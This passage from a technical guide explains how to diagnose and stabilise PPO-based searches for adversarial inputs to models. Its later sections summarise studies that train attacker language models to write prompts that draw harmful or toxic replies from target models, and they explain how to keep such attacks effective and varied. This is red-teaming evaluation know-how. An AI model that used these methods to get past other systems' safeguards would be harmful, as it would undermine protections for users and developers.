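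A single-step search on one input has only one state, so a single divergence value describes how far the whole policy has moved since it drew the batch. The evaluator can compute this value after every gradient step and stop reusing the batch when it passes a threshold. By the formula of Wang, Priye and colleagues, reweighted draws are worth a fraction $e^{-\nu^2}$ of the same number of fresh ones. If 3,072 means each shift by 1%, 50 old draws are worth about 37 new ones. At 3%, they are worth about 3. The old draws keep 95% of their value at a shift of about 0.4%.

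## Unstable runs and how to recognise them

A failing PPO search seldom stops with an error message. The program keeps sending queries, and the average reward may look steady long after the policy has stopped improving. A few other metrics usually show the problem earlier. Most can be calculated from data the program already has, without extra queries. The exceptions are the repeat-query variance, which requires sending the same input several times, and the held-out success rate, which the evaluator measures on starting inputs kept out of training.

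| What to log | Warning sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratios before the first gradient step | Any value other than 1 | Wrong stored probabilities | Fix the code |
| Divergence between old and new policy, clip fraction | Both climb from batch to batch | Steps too large for the current spread | Lower the learning rate or make fewer passes |
| Entropy, or the average spread | Falls quickly while success is still low | Premature narrowing | Hold the spread up for longer |
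| Explained variance | Zero or below | A critic worse than a constant | Use the batch mean until the critic improves |
| Share of non-zero rewards | Close to zero | Errors too rare to learn from | Reward partial progress |
| Repeat-query variance | Large compared with the variance of the rewards | A model that answers at random | Use more draws per update |
| Held-out success rate | Peaks and then falls | Any of the above | Go back to the best checkpoint |

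### Noisy gradients and hidden code details

The fragility of these methods has been well known since about 2018. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with PPO and its forerunner TRPO. They treated a gradient estimate from ten million steps as the true gradient and compared estimates from fewer steps with it. At about 2,000 steps, the usual batch size, the estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The match got worse as training went on and as the tasks got harder. The critic predicted its own training targets well, but on a walking robot its predictions differed from the true expected returns by about 50%.

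The robots kept improving despite noisy gradients, so noise alone is not a fault. The critic helped even though it was inaccurate, and agents without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

An evaluator can't afford ten million queries to find the true gradient, but splitting each batch in half gives a rough substitute. The program computes one gradient from each half and takes the cosine $c$ between them. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between the full batch's gradient and the true one is about

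$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}$$

A cosine of 0.05 between the halves therefore means about 0.31 for the full batch. Single values of $c$ are noisy, so averaging them over many updates is better. In a multi-step search, all the steps of an episode should go into the same half.

A second study, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, lists nine details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Each average score below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

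| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the implementation details changed the scores by up to 557, 421 and 444 points on the three robots, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed them by at most 242, 99 and 224. The version without clipping scored higher than plain PPO on every robot, but it had an advantage because a search had selected which details to include.

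Some of these defaults can damage a search for adversarial inputs. For example, the standard code often limits each reward to between −10 and 10. In McFadden and colleagues' malware search, a success earns 100 and each penalty is 1. The limit would cut the success reward to 10, so an episode that succeeded after more than ten penalties would have a negative total. The log should therefore record both the reward that the environment returns and the reward that reaches the training algorithm.

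### Bad draws that push the policy away

PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch, and draws with negative advantages make this risky. Suppose the policy draws a single number $a$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-probability of the draw is

$$\log\pi(a)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

An ordinary policy gradient step moves the mean in proportion to

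$$\hat A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

If the advantage $\hat A$ is positive, the mean moves towards the draw and slows down as it gets closer. If the advantage is negative, the mean moves away, and each step is larger than the last because the distance has grown. If each step increases the distance by 10%, 50 steps on one bad draw multiply it by 117.

The good draws in a batch pull the mean $\mu$ the other way, but not always enough. Subtracting the batch's average reward makes the advantages sum to zero, so the terms containing $\mu$ cancel in the total and the push is the same wherever $\mu$ is. The mean then drifts at a constant speed without settling.

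The spread can make matters worse. The gradient for $\log\sigma$ is

$$\hat A\left(\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

Once the mean is more than one standard deviation from a bad draw, that draw also reduces $\sigma$, which makes the next push on the mean stronger.

PPO keeps the policy from running away from a bad sample because its objective contains the probability ratio. The ratio falls as the policy moves away from the sample, so the sample's gradient shrinks, and clipping soon sets it to zero.

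Two checks help show whether this protection works. Before the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio should be 1 apart from rounding. If some aren't, the program has probably stored the wrong probabilities, for instance by leaving out a mask or recording an action after clipping it. The second check, after each pass, is to estimate the KL divergence by averaging $w-1-\log w$ over the batch, where $w$ is the ratio. Including $w-1$ steadies the estimate by making every term non-negative, and $w-1$ itself averages zero over fresh draws from the old policy.

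### A spread that shrinks too early

Clipping doesn't stop the policy from narrowing before it reaches a good region. Hämäläinen and colleagues show this on a problem where the action $a$ is two numbers, the reward is $-\|a\|^2$, and the best action is zero. The policy's Gaussian shrank while it was still some way from zero, and progress then became slow.

The expected reward explains why. If both numbers have the same spread,

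$$J(\mu,\sigma)=-\|\mu\|^2-2\sigma^2$$

Where the reward curves downwards, a smaller $\sigma$ raises $J$ even if the mean is far from the optimum, because scattered draws do worse on average. $J$ does not account for how useful a wide spread will be for later batches. Where the reward is a straight slope, $\sigma$ has no effect on the expected reward, so only noise changes $\sigma$.

A narrow curve also slows the mean, because the clip range limits how many standard deviations the mean can usefully move per batch. Suppose each batch moves the mean by 0.2 standard deviations and narrows the spread by 5%. The moves form a geometric series that sums to 0.2/0.05 = 4 initial standard deviations. If the best input is further away, the search never reaches it.

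Hämäläinen and colleagues propose PPO-CMA, which borrows its fixes from CMA-ES, a gradient-free search that also adapts a bell curve. PPO-CMA removes clipping and trains only on positive advantages, so it always fits the curve to draws that did well, and the curve can't diverge from the data. To use the bad draws as well, it reflects each one through the mean and reverses the sign of its advantage. With a mean of 0.3, it treats a bad draw at 0.5 as a good one at 0.1. This is reasonable if the reward is roughly linear near the mean. The assumption is weaker farther away, so the method gives less weight to draws there.

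PPO-CMA also updates the spread before the mean. Suppose the mean is 0 and the good draws are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their standard deviation around their own average is 0.16, so moving the mean first would make the curve very narrow. Measured around the old mean, it is 1.01, which keeps the curve wide in the direction of progress. The method also fits the spread to several recent batches, not only the latest one, which widens the curve further when the mean keeps moving in the same direction.

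Hämäläinen and colleagues compared the two methods in nine simulated control environments, with five seeds for each setting and 31,500 runs in total. Both methods used the same code and the best settings from an extensive search. PPO-CMA did clearly better in every environment except the inverted pendulum, where it was slower at first. With the full method's score set to 1, the version without reflection scored 0.82. When the spread was also fitted to the latest batch alone, the score fell to 0.71, and updating the spread and mean together lowered it to 0.57.

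The printed loss formula lacks a factor of one half on the squared term. Code that copies it would fit twice the correct variance, making the standard deviation 41% too large.

Viquerat and colleagues saw the same early narrowing in an older version of single-step PPO, where one network set both the mean and the spread. They switched to separate networks for the mean, the spread and the correlations. It is simpler to stop training the spread and lower it on a fixed schedule, as the PPO developers did for some of their robot results. The schedule needs tuning by hand, as an entropy bonus does.

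For a policy that outputs many continuous values, the average of $\log\sigma$ is the easiest way to track the spread. The entropy of a Gaussian can be negative (a standard deviation of 0.1 gives −0.88), so its trend matters more than its value.

### Entropy in policies that choose from a list

When a policy picks from a list or writes text, $e^H$ converts its entropy $H$ into an effective number of choices, so an entropy of 2 corresponds to about 7 equally likely options. Most recent work on the loss of this variety studies language models trained with GRPO on tasks that a program can grade. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) added up the entropy changes caused by each token's update and found that the decreases consistently outweighed the increases.

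Entropy can fall even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping alone changes entropy in this case. When an action's ratio rises above the upper limit, clipping removes updates that would raise its probability further but keeps those that lower it, so on balance the action loses probability. Rare actions reach this limit most easily, and making them rarer lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because it removes updates that would further reduce the probability of actions that have already become less likely. Raising the upper limit or moving the lower limit closer to 1 can therefore slow the fall.

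Random rewards affect the policy's entropy even without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that they lower entropy on average when the policy is fairly balanced and raise it when the policy is very lopsided. With two options, the effect reverses when the likelier option has a probability of 82.4%.

An evaluator can test whether a fall in entropy reflects learning by running a control with made-up random rewards. In a single-step search, this control needs no queries to the model under test. If entropy falls about as fast in the control as in the real search, the fall is weak evidence of what the policy has learned.

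Comparing two searches by when they collapse can also mislead. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) points out that a run may lose entropy later only because it learns more slowly, so the paper compares runs at the same training score.

### A critic that predicts poorly

A bad critic puts errors into every advantage. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show what the explained variance measures:

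$$\text{explained variance}=\frac{q_{\text{state}}-q_{\text{critic}}}{q_{\text{state}}+q_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{state}}$ is the variance of the true expected reward across states, $q_{\text{critic}}$ is the variance of the critic's errors, and $q_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance that no critic could predict. A value of zero means the critic's errors are as large as the differences between states that it should predict.

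A language model trained with PPO on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban had low explained variance, unusually large gradients and an unstable success rate for about the first 150 updates. Two remedies made training faster and steadier: using the batch mean instead of the critic for the first 50 updates, and training the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy started to learn. When noise was added to a well-trained critic's predictions in a second puzzle, performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed at the highest level, which is good evidence that poor predictions cause the damage.

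EVPO uses the critic when the explained variance is positive and the batch mean otherwise. Its best success rate on Sokoban was 60%, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. The results were much closer on competition mathematics, at 42% for EVPO, 37% for PPO and 38% for GRPO. Raising or lowering the threshold from zero made the results worse.

Explained variance ignores any constant error, so a critic that is always 10 too high can still score 1. The log should therefore include the critic's average error too. Noise can also lower the score. If $q_{\text{state}}$ is 1 and $q_{\text{noise}}$ is 3, even a perfect critic scores only 0.25.

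A high explained variance does not guarantee a stable run either. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) trained language models to write programs, and one of the critics it tested reached an explained variance near 1 only after the policy had collapsed. A collapsed policy earns much the same reward every time, which is easy to predict. The runs took a single policy step per batch, so clipping had almost no effect, and several still collapsed.

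Zhou and colleagues trace the instability to two causes, one of which is discarding unfinished attempts. If neither the policy nor the critic learns from these attempts, training raises the average reward of finished attempts and ignores how many finish. A policy that finishes 20% of the time with an average reward of 0.8 then scores higher than one that finishes 90% of the time with an average of 0.5. In one of their runs, the share of unfinished attempts approached 100% while the reward of the finished ones improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep unfinished attempts in the critic's training and exclude them only from the policy's. A search that discards timed-out queries could fail in the same way, so the evaluator should log how many it discards.

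The second cause is that inputs with highly variable rewards dominate the critic's updates. The expected squared gradient for an input contains the critic's squared error plus the variance of the rewards, and the variance becomes the larger term as the critic improves. Dividing each input's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards reduces this imbalance. None of three runs collapsed with both fixes and smaller critic batches, while two of three collapsed with only the fix for unfinished attempts.

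Even a perfect critic can add noise to the gradient estimate in special cases. *ABC* (2026) gives the example of a policy choosing between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. If it picks the first with probability $p$, the variance of the gradient estimate is $p(1-p)^3$ with no baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the exact expected reward as the baseline. At $p=0.9$, the baseline multiplies the variance by 64, because the best baseline is $1-p$, or 0.1, and zero is much closer to 0.1 than the expected reward of 0.9 is. At $p=0.01$, where errors are rare, the baseline makes almost no difference.

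### Rewards that are almost always zero

Since identical rewards teach the policy nothing, the rewards need some variance. For rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of $g$ samples, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance within a group as

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. With groups of eight, this is 0.22 at a success rate of 50% and 0.009 at 1%. The paper also describes how low entropy and constant rewards reinforce each other. A narrow policy keeps drawing similar answers with the same reward, so it gets no signal to change. At training step 10, the most heavily fine-tuned model had 4.3 times less entropy, by the paper's measure, than the most lightly fine-tuned one. By step 400 the gap had grown to 12.3 times.

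The quantity to log is the share of non-zero rewards or, if failures carry a penalty, the share of batches with more than one reward value. It is worth checking before training starts. If 300 random draws produce no error, the success rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no errors only 5% of the time.

A bug can also keep the reward stuck at zero. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a catalogue of failed training runs, lists the code that extracts the answer among the first things to check. An evaluator can test the reward function on an input that the model is known to get wrong and see whether the function returns a success.

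If the code is right, the remedy is to make success more common or to reward progress towards it. If the model returns scores, the evaluator can use the margin as the reward, because it differs for almost every draw. If the model returns only labels, the evaluator can start with a generous distortion budget and tighten it as the policy improves, or train first on inputs that the model finds hard.

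### A model that answers differently each time

Some models return a different score when they receive the same input again, because they sample their answers or the service adds noise as a defence. The evaluator can measure this noise by sending 40 inputs five times each and averaging the variance of each input's scores. If that average is 0.40 and the rewards in a training batch have a variance of 0.50, only 0.10 comes from differences between the inputs. The search then needs about five times as many draws to estimate the gradient as accurately as it would without the noise.

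Repeating each query during training doesn't help. With $N$ queries, $m$ repeats per input, a variance of $q_b$ between inputs and a repeat-query variance of $q_r$, the variance of an average over the batch is

$$\frac{m\,q_b+q_r}{N}$$

This is smallest when $m$ is 1. In the example, sending every input four times raises it from $0.5/N$ to $0.8/N$, so new inputs are a better use of the queries.

The evaluator needs repeats for any input they mean to keep. Among 1,000 equally harmful inputs with this much noise, the highest score will be about 2.0 above the true value on average. A rule that keeps a change whenever the score improves has the same weakness, because it also keeps changes that scored higher only by chance.

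Noise also lowers the explained variance, but by Pan and colleagues' formula it doesn't change the sign. Zero is therefore still the right threshold for a randomised model, although a single batch may fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

### A policy that worsens after its best point

The last policy in a run is often not the best one. *Single-step deep reinforcement learning for open-loop control of laminar and turbulent flows* (Ghraieb, Viquerat and colleagues, 2021) describes how one large update can produce a bad policy, which then has to learn from the poor samples it draws.

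Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common this is for PPO. They ran seven control tasks with 30 seeds each and tested every policy along the way from 500 starting states. Their measure of degradation is

$$\frac{\text{best}-\text{current}}{\text{best}-\min(\text{current},\ \text{average so far})}$$

If the best success rate was 60%, the average so far is 30% and the current rate is 45%, the degradation is 0.5. The median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar lander to 0.44 on a two-legged walker, and tended to be higher on the more complex robots.

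Experiments also compared three ways to choose the final policy: taking the last one, taking the one with the best recent training rewards, and testing policies on a few fresh episodes, which uses up to 20% of the training steps. Excluding ties, testing on fresh episodes found a better policy than taking the last one in 66% of cases with low degradation, 95% with moderate degradation and 100% with high degradation. Choosing by training rewards was little better than taking the last policy, probably because those rewards mix results from several policies and come from the same data as the updates.

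In a search on a single input, a late decline only wastes queries, provided the program has logged the worst valid input. A decline matters more for a reusable policy, because the evaluator will apply one checkpoint to new inputs. The evaluator should choose that checkpoint by testing on enough starting inputs from outside the training set. Verma reports that a ranking of models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

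### A worked diagnosis

The following log is invented. It describes a reusable single-step policy that sets 48 numbers, the colours of a 4 by 4 grid of patches, and receives the margin as its reward. Each update uses 500 queries. The success rate is measured on 500 held-out images, with up to 20 queries per image.

| Update | Average reward | Held-out success | Explained variance | Average spread | KL divergence | Ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 |
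|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | 4% | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 15% |
| 100 | −2.1 | 15% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 200 | −1.5 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 41% |
| 300 | −1.4 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 400 | −1.4 | 19% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 81% |

The held-out success rate peaked around update 200, and the last 100,000 queries made the policy worse. This decline is not visible in the average reward, which on its own suggests that the search has converged.

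Sparse rewards can't be the cause, because the margin differs for almost every draw. If the evaluator also sends 40 inputs five times each and each input gets the same score every time, that rules out a randomised model. The critic's predictions were worse than a constant at the start, but they improved well before the decline.

The most likely cause is the spread, which has shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its initial value. With so little variety, 20 draws for one image are hardly better than one, which would explain why success fell while the average reward held steady. The rise in explained variance is also consistent with this, because similar draws earn similar rewards.

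The policy's mean moves less per update in absolute terms as training goes on, even though the KL divergence rises, because the spread shrinks faster than the steps do. If the divergence comes almost entirely from the mean, it equals half the squared distance the mean moves, measured in standard deviations. On that assumption, the mean moves 0.020 standard deviations per number at update 1, or 0.010 in absolute terms. At update 400 it moves 0.114 standard deviations, but only 0.002 in absolute terms.

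The evaluator should run two short continuations from the update 200 checkpoint, one with the spread held at 0.4 and one with a lower learning rate. If only the first improves held-out success, the problem was that the spread narrowed too early. If neither does, the policy may already be near its best with a 4 by 4 grid.

### How many seeds a claim needs

Claims about the search method require repeated runs, because two runs with different random seeds can end very differently. A single run is enough to show that a model makes a particular error if that run finds an input that reliably causes the error.

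*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* reports a 95% interval of 3,157 to 3,426 for PPO's average score on the walker task, using at least 80 agents. The standard deviation across single runs must therefore have been about 600 or more. With only five runs, the interval would be about ±760, which is larger than the 557 points that the code details added.

A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is to use $16\,(s/\Delta)^2$ runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method and detecting a 2-point difference takes 100.

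Claims about stability also need many runs. If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a collapse lower that limit to about 10%. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, two of three runs collapsed with one method and none of three with the other. If the methods were equally stable and two of the six runs collapsed, both would come from the first method 20% of the time.

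What counts as a run depends on the type of search. If the evaluator trains a new policy for each image, 200 images provide 200 separate runs, but a reusable policy tested on 200 images is one run because all the results depend on the same training. For a reusable policy, five seeds are enough to show a large gap, and about 30, the number Echevarrieta and colleagues used, is a reasonable target for moderate gaps.

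## Searches that keep finding the same failure

A policy trained only to maximize reward tends to produce many versions of the same failure, even in a stable run with correct code. An evaluator who wants to know the different ways a model fails learns little from 500 versions of one failure. The repetition doesn't matter to someone who needs only one error on one photograph, because they can stop the search at the first success.

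### Why maximizing reward narrows the policy

Let $R(x)$ be the reward for input $x$, and $R_{\max}$ the highest reward that any input can earn. For every policy,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)R(x)\;\le\;\sum_x\pi(x)R_{\max}=R_{\max}$$

The two sides are equal only if the policy never picks an input that earns less than $R_{\max}$. If only one input earns $R_{\max}$, the best policy picks it every time, as in the earlier example with errors of 1, 2 and 4. It should never pick an input that earns 99% as much.

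When rewards are only 0 or 1, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over the successes is optimal, including one that always picks the same success. Gradient training still favours the successes that are already more likely. If the policy has a separate logit for each input, the gradient for the logit of $x$ is $\pi(x)\,(R(x)-J)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of choosing $x$, $R(x)$ is its reward and $J$ is the expected reward. In this search, a success is an input that makes the model under test fail. Suppose two such inputs each earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, while all other inputs earn 0. Then $J$ is 0.15 and the gradients are 0.085 and 0.0425. The likelier input's logit rises twice as fast, so the gap between the two widens even though they earn the same reward.

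### What an entropy bonus changes

The usual first remedy is PPO's entropy bonus, with its weight written here as a temperature, $\tau$. Let $\pi^*(x)=e^{R(x)/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(x)/\tau}$ over all inputs. Then $R(x)=\tau\log\pi^*(x)+\tau\log Z$, and substituting this gives

$$J(\pi)+\tau H(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. It gives each input a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$. Suppose the only possible inputs are three failures with rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0.

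| Temperature | First failure | Second failure | Third failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 42% | 7% | 1.89 |
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 1.80 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such an optimum gives every action some probability and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But that probability may be very small. At a temperature of 0.1, the third failure comes up about once in 30,000 queries.

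A higher temperature also spreads probability over inputs that cause no failure. If the example included a million harmless inputs with a reward of 0, only about one draw in 9,400 would be a failure of any kind at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, nearly every draw would be a failure, but the third failure would be as rare as it was without the harmless inputs. It would come up at most about once in 2,500 draws at any temperature.

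Entropy also counts differences that don't matter for the evaluation. If a policy writes 100 words and picks each from two synonyms at random, it can produce $2^{100}$ different texts with an entropy of about 69 nats, and all of them may expose the same failure. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports this problem in a language model trained to attack another one. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and published remedies that preserve the entropy of individual words did not make its attacks more varied.

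*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. If training treats the divided reward as a fixed number, the average update becomes $\sum_x R(x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$, which is zero when probabilities are proportional to rewards. The three failures would then have probabilities of 41%, 39% and 20%. But the reward for an input with a one-in-a-million probability would be multiplied by a million, which could make the gradient extremely noisy.

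### Staying close to a reference model

When the policy is a language model, most of the harmless alternatives are gibberish. Developers therefore often penalize divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the policy before training:

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The entropy bonus is the special case in which $\pi_0$ is uniform (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

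With this penalty, the search depends heavily on what the reference model already does. Suppose the reference model generates inputs that trigger the three failures with probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and harmless inputs otherwise. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy triggers them with probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 6.6%. The most severe failure is still the rarest, and 89% of queries trigger no failure.

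A smaller $\beta$ makes failures more common. In theory, it doesn't reduce their variety when rewards are 0 or 1, because the ideal distribution multiplies the reference probability of every failure by the same factor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why variety may still fall in practice. A neural network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Among the policies it can represent, a small $\beta$ favours the one that finds failures most often, and a policy that repeats one reliable failure succeeds nearly every time.

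The penalty for diverging from the reference model can be weak. If the policy restricts the reference model to a subset of its outputs with total probability $q$, the divergence is $-\log q$. At $\beta=0.005$, a gain of one percentage point in the success rate offsets a divergence of 2. The policy could therefore drop 86% of what the reference model would write if doing so raised the success rate by one point.

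### Rewarding novelty and setting separate goals

Two studies from 2024 addressed this problem more directly in red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The first, *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024), used PPO to train a small language model to write prompts. The main reward was a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply was. The study added an entropy bonus, a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and rewards for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning.

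In the text continuation task, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied without reducing the share of toxic replies. The entropy bonus alone had only a slight effect. A larger penalty for diverging from the reference model increased variety but made the prompts less effective, and no penalty weight matched the novelty rewards on both variety and effectiveness.

Novelty rewards have to be weighted carefully, because a policy can earn them with prompts that are new but useless. The rewards also change during training. A prompt earns less when the policy repeats it, so a critic trained on the earlier rewards will overestimate its value.

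In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate many goals, each with its own test of success. Their policy made several attempts at each goal and received more reward if a new attempt differed from the previous ones. Those earlier attempts were part of the policy's state, so a critic could also use the information that the novelty reward depended on.

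In the search for prompts that elicit unsafe replies, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time but scored only 0.02 for diversity. The untrained model succeeded 1% of the time and scored 0.24. The multi-step method succeeded 86% of the time and scored 0.15, but its separate goals contributed less than these figures suggest. When judged by each goal's own test, it succeeded only 3% of the time, because the policy mostly learned to satisfy a general content filter that was also part of the reward.

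### Three runs that lost variety while improving

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing during training. One language model, the attacker, wrote prompts meant to make a second model, the defender, give harmful answers, and a third model judged the answers. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO, which has no critic, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model had a weight of 0.005.

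Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates and one defender update. For every attacker update, the attacker generated 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours. The defender then trained to refuse the prompts that had worked.

To measure variety, Tava converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for behaviour $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. The share of diversity retained is

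$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the prompts are as spread out as the untrained attacker's. Tava computed the value from eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours not used in training, and measured success against the original defender.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
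| Diversity retained, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Round 12, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-prompt success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-prompt success, round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Tava had decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% interval fell below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. All three runs met this standard at round 12 and none did earlier. By then, the average prompt was up to twice as long as at the start. Longer prompts tend to have closer embeddings, so Tava also compared prompts of similar length. The adjusted intervals were all below 1, but each extended above 0.75. This is good evidence that the attackers lost variety, but weaker evidence that they lost a quarter of it.

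The result is also somewhat less firm than it looks, because Tava stopped training after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. Diversity had fluctuated during training. Run 1, for example, recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

A program sorted successful prompts into seven broad families of strategy. Over all three runs, the share from one family rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But run 3 lost as much diversity as the others and still ended with four families that each supplied between 17% and 32% of successes. Counting families would have understated its loss of diversity, because prompts within a family can become more alike while the mix of families stays balanced.

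Early in training, the prompts in two runs became more varied than the untrained attacker's, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times the spread. An evaluator who logs failures throughout training may therefore collect a more varied set than one who samples only from the final policy.

### A fixed target narrows the search sooner

In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause with three more runs. One repeated the original setup, one never updated the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. Each iteration is one attacker update, so iteration 24 corresponds to round 12 above.

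| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful prompts, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful prompts, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

A search on a fixed model under test most resembles the run with the frozen defender, which was the first to narrow. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but hardly changed how narrow the attacks finally became. The lower learning rate also delayed it, partly because the attacker improved more slowly.

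The true gap at iteration 12 is probably smaller than the difference between 0.891 and 0.496. The three earlier runs with a co-trained defender had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 by that point, so 0.891 was the highest of four, and the four average 0.763. Testing the single frozen run against those four gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The frozen run also had an unusually large update at iteration 2, with an average divergence of 2,562 from the reference model, while nearly all other updates stayed below 3. This may have started the narrowing early.

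Tava's evidence suggests that the reward causes this repetition. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier runs, successful prompts were more similar to each other than prompts overall were. In the new runs, the prompts most similar to a previous success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other prompts. Rewarding only success therefore favours a narrow region of prompts, and each update probably makes the attacker more likely to generate prompts from that region. In the last four iterations of the frozen run, 80% to 92% of training prompts began with the same four words.

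The study also ruled out the random selection of prompts for each update as an explanation. Each update used at most 512 prompts, but these were about as varied as the rest. Tava did not try a different reward or measure whether updates made particular successful prompts more likely. The reward is the best remaining explanation, but no experiment has yet tested it directly.

### Paying for variety in questions about photographs

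Jain and colleagues did change the reward, in their GRPO search for questions that a vision-language model answers wrongly. For a question $q$, their reward is

$$R(q)=c_1\,(\text{new meaning}+\text{new opening})\cdot V\cdot(1-C)-c_2\,(1-V)$$

$V$ is 1 if the question is valid, and $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct. The term for new meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest question the model has already got wrong for the same photograph. The term for a new opening is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier questions with the same first two words. For the tenth question that starts with "How many", this term is only 0.1.

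Jain and colleagues trained a questioner with three billion parameters on 1,000 photographs and tested it against a model of the same size. The model wrongly answered 47.58% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 39.89% for the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.20% for the untrained questioner. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts, while the methods without reinforcement learning covered at most 109.

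| Novelty terms in the reward | Wrong answers | Skills covered | Entropy of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.70% | 108 | 0.16 |
| Meaning | 56.54% | 118 | 0.19 |
| Meaning and opening | 47.58% | 126 | 0.53 |

The search with the full reward had a failure rate 19 percentage points lower but covered 18 more skills. An evaluator who looked only at failure rates would choose the narrowest search. The skill count alone could also mislead. The untrained questioner covered 109 skills, almost the same as the search without novelty terms, but its openings had an entropy of 0.30, nearly twice as high.

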